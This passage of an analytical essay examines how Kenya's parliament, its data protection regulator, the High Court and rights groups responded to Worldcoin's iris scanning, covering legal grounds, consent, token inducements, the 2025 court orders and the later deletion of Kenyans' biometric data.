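Blania had invited some of this by describing a global financial network. Still, the reasoning doesn't explain why the committee wanted to shut down only Worldcoin, while regulating and taxing cryptocurrency in general. Kenyans already traded cryptocurrencies on a large scale, and Raso had told the House that more than four million were trading bitcoin. If decentralised money endangered the state, Worldcoin added little to an existing danger.

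The report also accused Tools for Humanity of "acts of espionage". The committee found that the Orb could send iris images, converted into code, to servers abroad, and that importers had declared it as a biometric scanner although it was a telecommunication device. A state cybercrime body had told MPs that Worldcoin entered Kenya disguised as a research project (The Standard, *Worldcoin came into Kenya disguised as a research project, Parliament told*). These findings suggest that officials did not know what they were letting in, but they do not show that Worldcoin was spying for anyone. The summaries by Nation.Africa, BitcoinKE and Vellum mention no evidence that a foreign government received the data.

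The findings about compliance were stronger. Neither Tools for Humanity company appeared in Kenya's business register, and the contractors that collected data had not registered with the ODPC as the law required. BitcoinKE reported that Worldcoin kept collecting sensitive data after the ODPC's order of 30 May 2023, and that the committee also accused it of registering people after the August suspension. Blania had told MPs that his company broke no data protection law and that the regulator had reviewed and approved its applications, but registration did not exempt the company from a later order.

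The committee also made mistakes. Walubengo, a Kenyan technology lecturer who summarised the report, noted that people often wrongly assume the data regulator authorises companies to operate. He called Worldcoin's ideals "very noble" and introduced Altman as the man behind ChatGPT, but he described the project's aim as creating digital identities and distributing wealth, and did not present World ID as a response to AI.

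Mureithi (2024) writes in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* that the committee's report grouped AI with blockchain and virtual assets as technologies whose risks called for more responsive regulation. No published summary mentions the committee considering whether AI might give websites a reason to ask for proof of personhood. On that evidence, MPs answered the claims about money, data and sovereignty but neither accepted nor rejected the founders' central claim.

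### The recommendations and what became of them

According to Vellum, the committee recommended that:

- the authorities disable Worldcoin's online platforms, block its websites and suspend its physical presence until Kenya had a legal framework;
- investigators look into everyone involved, and take legal action, within three months;
- the government develop rules for virtual assets within six months;
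- foreign companies prove that they have registered as businesses before they can register to handle data;
- companies fully disclose how they will use and store Kenyans' data;
- the government create a "regulatory sandbox" for data projects that use new technology.

A sandbox lets a company test a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox was the recommendation that could most easily have led to a test of World ID itself, for example by checking whether it reduced fake accounts on a Kenyan service. Vellum doubted that blocking Worldcoin's platforms would work, since people could install the app from a file instead of an app store.

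The report would take effect only if the full National Assembly adopted it, and the six-month deadline for new cryptocurrency rules would start only then. In April 2024, Mureithi was still asking the committee's chair about the report's status. In response to his questions, Tools for Humanity said it remained committed to showing Kenyan regulators that it complied with the rules.

Kindiki told MPs in August 2023 that it was "just a matter of time" before the authorities held people to account. In June 2024 the police closed the criminal investigation without bringing charges.

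## How the regulator, the High Court and rights groups answered

By the time MPs debated Worldcoin, the ODPC had been arguing with Tools for Humanity for more than a year about the company's legal grounds for collecting Kenyans' data. Justice Roselyne Aburili's High Court judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) summarises their letters, in which the ODPC questioned whether the company needed the scans at all. The court case was more about whether people had properly agreed to be scanned.

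### Whether the scans were necessary

The ODPC first wrote to Tools for Humanity in April 2022, asking for its legal ground and its safeguards. The company replied that the project had two phases, and called the first a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", so scanning Kenyans at that stage probably served partly to train the system. The company submitted an impact assessment in June, but the ODPC found the legal grounds unclear and told it to restrict its use of Kenyans' data. In July the company said it had stopped Orb sign-ups, but it refused to block its app or the operators' portal and complained that a 60-day delay was disproportionate.

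On 5 September 2022 the ODPC examined the company's legal grounds for processing data in more detail. Tools for Humanity wanted to rely on several at once, but the ODPC allowed only one for each use of data. The company also claimed that legal duties required the processing, and its letters mentioned "know your customer" rules, which make financial firms check who their clients are. The ODPC replied that a company must point to a duty that already exists. For example, a cryptocurrency firm cannot justify collecting passports now because it expects Parliament to require passport checks next year.

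The company also claimed legitimate interest as a legal ground. The ODPC rejected this because less intrusive methods could achieve the same objective. If another method works as well, the founders' claim that only iris scans would do also fails.

Whether the ODPC was right depends on the objective. An operator could check that a person is human by looking at them, and the company could perhaps have given each Kenyan adult one share of tokens by checking national ID numbers against a list. Neither method would give everyone in the world exactly one credential, because some people have no documents and others have documents from two countries. The judge's summary of the letter does not specify the objective or the alternatives the ODPC had in mind.

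Which methods are less intrusive is also debatable. An ID check reveals a person's name, which an iris scan does not, but people can't replace an iris as they can a stolen document. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, found that collecting face and iris images was "not necessary, and excessive", since there were other ways to verify participants' identity. Worldcoin could answer that it only wanted to know whether people had enrolled before, not who they were.

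In May 2023 the ODPC told the company that all its grounds, including consent and the performance of a contract, were inadequate. It ordered both Tools for Humanity companies to stop collecting iris and face data and to prove within 14 days that people had validly consented. The US company replied in June that it intruded as little as possible because it used zero-knowledge proofs and data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose requires). It also argued that face images were not sensitive data.

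Zero-knowledge proofs stop websites from tracking people who use a World ID, but the Orb has already scanned those people's eyes by then, so the proofs don't address the ODPC's objection. Data minimisation is more relevant, since deleting photographs after a scan makes the scan less intrusive. But the ODPC had asked whether a different method would work, and Worldcoin had a better answer in its white paper, that other methods cannot reliably pick out one person among billions. The judge's account of the correspondence doesn't show the company making that argument.

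Besides irises, the project collected phone contacts, location, and estimates of age range, skin colour and gender, according to MZIZI Africa, which summarised the ODPC's eventual findings. MZIZI Africa does not specify which data users had to provide and which were optional. Still, even if a worldwide check for duplicates requires irises, it is hard to see why it would require phone contacts.

### Why the ODPC's directives had little effect

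On 14 September 2022 the company's lawyers told the ODPC that their clients would go on processing sensitive data despite the directive of 23 June. Aburili called this "utter defiance". The restriction still applied, because it lasted until 60 days had passed or the company gave a lawful ground, "whichever is later", and the ODPC had not accepted any of the company's grounds. That full wording appears in an earlier ruling by Justice Kanyi Kimondo, the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024). Aburili's summary leaves out "whichever is later", and without those words the restriction would have ended on 22 August, when the 60 days ran out.

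The ODPC registered the German company as a data controller the next day. Kimondo blamed the regulator's "laxity" for much of what followed, and called its cancellation of the registration a year later "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". This criticism is harsh, since registration is not a licence and the ODPC had kept objecting. But the ODPC had registered a company whose lawyers had said it would not comply, and Blania could later tell MPs that the regulator had approved his company's applications.

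According to MZIZI Africa, the Worldcoin Foundation then took over the project while the ODPC was still reviewing Tools for Humanity's impact assessment, and did not submit its own. The ODPC told the companies to stop, but recruitment increased once Worldcoin had introduced its token and continued until five other government agencies intervened.

Techweez (2026) argued in an opinion piece that the state lacked the means to detect and halt the project early. The letters support only the claim about halting it, because they show that the ODPC found out about the collection more than a year before the launch but could not make the company obey.

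The ODPC set out its findings in a 34-page determination, which JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023) reported. MZIZI Africa's summary includes "distinguishing humans from AI online" among the project's aims, so the regulator had probably seen the claim. But its enforcement notice of 6 September 2023 dealt with other matters. Kimondo listed demands for simpler consent, a ban on operators handling users' phones, informed consent before anyone opted into data custody, and explicit consent to transfers abroad. None required the company to replace iris scans with a less intrusive method.

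### What people agreed to

A company with valid consent does not also need a legitimate interest, so Worldcoin could avoid the argument about less intrusive methods if people had freely agreed to the scans. The ODPC told the court that people had not freely agreed, and began with the consent form.

The form asked people to agree once to several uses of their data: calculating and comparing unique identifiers, improving algorithms, training AI models on iris images, detecting human users and training staff. People also agreed that the company could send their iris data to Germany and other countries, including the United States, India, Japan and the UK, to train neural networks, which are AI systems that learn patterns from examples.

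Issuing a World ID involves comparing identifiers and detecting humans. Training AI models might improve the service later, but a person can receive a World ID without contributing to that training. The form gave people no way to request the credential while refusing to have their eyes used to train AI. Aburili agreed with the ODPC that the law required separate consent for each use.

The company could have fixed this with a few separate tick boxes, and it may already have been making that change. By 2023 Worldcoin described storing images and training on them as optional, and the ODPC's notice that September also referred to people opting in. Aburili gave no date for the form, so some Kenyans may have had more choice than the form suggests.

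The evidence about operators was more damaging. Government investigators reported that some "Worldcoin staff" installed the app for users, accepted the terms on their behalf and scanned their irises without properly explaining the process or its purpose. Aburili accepted that this often happened, and named Platinum De Plus as one of the operators. The company said it had only marketed Worldcoin, and that users could withdraw their consent and delete their data. But the Data Protection Act defines consent as a person's own statement or clear action, so a user has not consented when an operator taps "accept" for them, however good the form is.

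Keeping operators away from phones would also have made it harder for them to divert a World ID to a buyer during enrolment.

### Tokens and free consent

The ODPC argued that people enrolled for the money, and that operators, who were paid for each person, had a reason to hurry them. Aburili agreed that the tokens undermined consent. She wrote that they could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who knew little about their privacy rights, and that people might feel they had to agree to receive the reward. She also held that consent was informed only if people knew what data the company was taking, why, how it would use and share it, what the risks were and how to withdraw. She found no evidence that the token offer had adequately addressed the risks.

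Thomas Scott, chief legal officer of Tools for Humanity, replied that participation was voluntary and informed, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary currency for data. Kimondo had already considered similar arguments in January 2024 and remained "doubtful" that everyone had given full or informed consent, partly because of the free tokens. Kimondo did accept the company's promise never to sell the data.

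Aburili's reasoning about the tokens is weaker than her reasoning about the form and the operators. She based a finding about everyone who enrolled on what people might have felt, and her judgment cites no testimony from any of them. Volunteers in medical trials often accept payment and still understand what they are agreeing to. Losing the chance of a reward is also different from suffering a penalty. But 7,000 shillings was a lot of money for someone without a job, and people had to be scanned to get it. The PCPD also considered it unfair that people in Hong Kong had to hand over biometric data to receive tokens with monetary value. Even without the tokens, the single consent and the operators' conduct were enough to support the finding that consent was invalid.

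Testimony was lacking partly because the case was brought by Katiba Institute and four other organisations, rather than by people whose irises had been scanned. Tools for Humanity argued that the organisations had no standing and should first have gone to the ODPC. Aburili held that only the people whose data was at stake could complain to the ODPC, so the organisations could go straight to court in the public interest.

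The company also said that it had filed an impact assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that the groups had not identified anything wrong with it. Aburili found that the companies had failed to conduct the assessment the law required. She gave little explanation, but the dates support her finding. The assessment should have come before data collection, which the Communications Authority said began in May 2021, over a year before the filing. The update came a month after the government suspended the project.

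### The orders of 5 May 2025

The court made three orders against the two Tools for Humanity companies, the Worldcoin Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus:

- They must not collect, process or transfer biometric data collected in Kenya with the Orb without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. The last three companies must also register as data controllers or processors first.
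- The court quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect, process or transfer such data without an adequate assessment and with consent induced by cryptocurrency.
- The companies had seven days to erase the biometric data they had taken from people in Kenya with the Orb, under the Data Protection Commissioner's supervision.

The rights groups had also asked the court to make the government issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. Aburili declined, because the ODPC had shown it was already working on legislation.

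None of this bans proof of personhood. If the companies registered, completed an adequate assessment and stopped offering tokens, they could scan irises in Kenya again without breaching the prohibition. They would still have to solve the other problems Aburili identified, including the single consent, the transfers of data abroad and the lack of technical approval for the Orb. The wording of the prohibition mentions only cryptocurrency, so it would not cover a gift of cash or phone credit, but Aburili's reasoning probably would, since she also questioned "financial or material incentives" in general.

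The judgment mentions AI only as something the company was training. Aburili did not weigh the benefit of telling humans from AI, and the company's case, as she summarised it, did not rely on that benefit. Arguing it might not have helped much. A project's value matters when a company relies on legitimate interest, but when it relies on consent, that value cannot make up for people not knowing what they agreed to. Because the company argued that Kenyans had chosen to take part, the case depended on how they had made that choice.

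### The rights groups and the 2026 study

Katiba Institute also read the prohibition as conditional, barring collection without an adequate assessment or with induced consent. Its executive director, Nora Mbagathi, said companies treat Africans as "an extractable data source" and use them to develop "emerging, often discriminatory, technologies".

The consent form supports the first part of this, since the company did ask to train AI on Kenyans' irises. The point about discrimination is less straightforward, because leaving Africans out of the training data could also cause discrimination. A system trained on too few African eyes might make more mistakes with Africans and wrongly turn more of them away. Mbagathi's objection is stronger as a complaint about who takes the data, on what terms and for whose profit.

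Amnesty International Kenya's *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin’s Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025) called the collection predatory and said it targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion. Amnesty welcomed the ruling as a message that nobody may turn Kenyans' data into a commodity "under the guise of innovation". Neither group discussed whether websites need proof that their users are human. Their objections did not depend on that question, since someone can believe that AI makes proof of personhood necessary and still object to how Worldcoin enrolled people.

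In *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska looked at the company's strategy instead. Regulatory entrepreneurship generally means building a business where the law is unclear or unfavourable and trying to change or settle the law along the way, as ride-hailing companies have done. They applied the idea to one case, Worldcoin's entry into Kenya, against the background of Kenyans' earlier challenge to the Huduma Namba identity scheme. They found that Worldcoin complied only minimally with data protection rules, took advantage of legal uncertainty and lobbied the executive, with partial success. Political, legal and regulatory opposition eventually closed the project.

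The ODPC's letters fit much of this account. Tools for Humanity relied on legal duties that did not yet exist, and its lawyers announced that it would carry on despite a directive. But "legal uncertainty" describes the tokens better than the iris scans. Kenya had no settled rules for cryptocurrency, whereas the Data Protection Act already required registration and an impact assessment, and the ODPC had put its objections in writing. We also cannot learn from one case how often companies succeed with this strategy.

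The study concludes more broadly that local agencies can use existing laws to assert control over new technology. Kenya did not need a law on AI or on proof of personhood to stop Worldcoin. The study also draws lessons for governing AI, and so treats Worldcoin as a technology that needs oversight, while its founders presented it as a defence against AI.

### Deletion and a possible return

Before the court ordered the companies to erase the data, Kimondo's ruling of January 2024 had required them to preserve personal data collected in Kenya between 19 April 2022 and 8 August 2023, because the ODPC wanted to secure it for continuing investigations. Scott had already told the ODPC that the Foundation held iris codes in the United States, and face and iris images in Italy or South Africa. It is unclear how the preservation order fitted with the Foundation's announcement in May 2024 that it had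 deleted its old database of iris codes.

Aburili's deadline for erasing the data was 12 May 2025. The ODPC confirmed in a public notice of 20 January 2026 that the company had "deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", according to The Standard's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*. Capital Business reported that the regulator considered the project fully compliant.

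Deletion also affects World ID's ability to limit each person to one credential. If the project no longer holds anything derived from a Kenyan's irises, that person could enrol again at an Orb abroad and would then have two World IDs, unless the project had cancelled the first. With about 350,000 Kenyans enrolled, this could create many duplicates, although few people are likely to travel to another country for a second scan. The operator of any system meant to give each person one credential faces the same choice when someone asks for their data to be deleted. It can cancel the credential along with the data, or keep enough data to recognise the person.

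No public report has emerged of an appeal against the 2025 judgment, and the deletion suggests that the company accepted the result in practice.

Before the judgment, the company wanted to return to Kenya. In December 2023, Biometric Update reported an unnamed source's prediction that it would resume full business there in early 2024. When the police closed their investigation in June 2024, Scott said that registration would resume soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Worldcoin to resume Kenya operations after police drop investigation*. The Star (2024) reported that the police had advised the company by letter to sort out its business registration and licensing first. No public report shows that sign-ups restarted then, or that World has tried to return since the judgment.
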